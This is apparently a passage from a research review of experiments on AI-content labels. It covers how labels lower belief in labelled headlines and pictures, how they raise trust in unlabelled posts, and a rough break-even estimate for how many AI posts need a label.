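Part of the remaining difference may come from whether participants saw labelled and unlabelled texts together. In the headline experiments, the two kinds appeared side by side. In Li and Yang's experiment, each person saw the label on all four texts or on none, so it couldn't make one text look worse than another. If the replicant effect applies, the penalty should be weaker in that case. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that is consistent with this. The AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines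 by 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6 when they saw both AI and human labels.

For the same reason, Li and Yang's result doesn't conflict with the earlier Airbnb experiments, although *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* presents it as a contrast. In the most similar of those experiments, every profile had a label, and trust didn't fall there either.

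The type of text is a less convincing explanation. A label could plausibly matter more on a short headline than on a 270-word article. But participants clearly judged the headlines on other things too, since they rated true ones about 26 points higher than false ones on the common scale, compared with 19 points for the Chinese health texts (both calculated here).

The effect of a label probably depends more on what readers are asked to rate. Labels most clearly lowered perceived accuracy and opinions of the source, while sharing and persuasion changed less or not at all. Willingness to share the headlines may have had little room to fall because it was already low, averaging 2.3 on the six-point scale.

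### What a label does to posts without one

If some posts have an AI label, readers may conclude that the rest are genuine. Researchers first saw this *implied truth effect* with fact-checking. When only some false headlines carried a warning, people became a little more likely to believe the others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the effect persists even when participants hear how the labelling works.

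Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025, they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, each a picture with very little text. Six pictures were real news photographs, and six were generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

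Both labels lowered belief in the labeled pictures by about 9 points out of 100 (0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations). This is at least twice the effect on headlines, perhaps because a picture is no longer evidence that something happened if AI made it, while a written claim can be true whoever wrote it.

Belief in the *unlabelled* pictures rose by 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.1. The rise was 2.4 points for genuine photographs and 1.1 points for AI pictures. The rise for AI pictures could be chance, and the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

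The evidence for text is thinner. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment. In the second experiment, unlabelled headlines gained 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from −0.8 to 2.2 (converted here), so a rise like the one in Germany is still possible. That experiment was also a poor test, because both groups, including the one that saw no labels, had read beforehand that any AI headlines would be labelled. Both therefore had reason to assume that an unlabelled headline was written by a human.

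### When most AI posts have no label

The German results allow a rough estimate of how many AI posts need a label before labelling lowers belief in AI posts overall. Suppose each labelled AI post loses 9.2 points and each unlabelled one gains 1.9. If c is the share of AI posts with a label, then:

average change = −9.2 × c + 1.9 × (1 − c)

| AI posts with a label | Average change in belief across all AI posts |
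|---|---|
| 5% | +1.3 |
| 10% | +0.8 |
| 17% | 0 |
| 50% | −3.7 |
| 90% | −8.1 |

The break-even point is about 17%. It would be 11% with the smaller gain measured for AI pictures alone, and 25% with a gain at the top of the interval. The calculation assumes that the gain stays the same whatever share of posts is labelled, which is doubtful. People who rarely see labels probably won't infer much from a missing one, while people who think the platform catches everything may trust unlabelled posts a great deal.

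Trusting unlabelled posts more is sometimes reasonable. In the experiment, half of the 12 posts were AI-made, but only three of the nine without a label were, so participants in the labelled groups had good reason to trust those nine a little more. Where labels are rare, a missing label is almost no evidence that a person wrote the post. If 20% of the posts in a feed are AI-made and one in ten of these has a label, about 18% of the unlabelled posts are still AI-made.

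Unlabelled posts also won't be a random selection. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on how platforms label AI content under EU law, cites studies in which labelled posts got less engagement, which gives even honest users a reason not to disclose AI use. Someone running a bot network has a much stronger reason. The label would then mainly penalise people who admit to using AI, while undisclosed bots would benefit from any extra trust in unlabelled posts. Labelling more of the honest users' posts wouldn't fix this, and it might lead readers to trust unlabelled posts more.

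In fact-checking research, adding a "Verified" label to headlines that had passed a check removed the extra trust in unchecked ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a similar label, such as "Human-made". To label written posts this way, a platform would first need to know which ones came from people, and the detectors that have had trouble with short or disguised posts can't reliably identify them.
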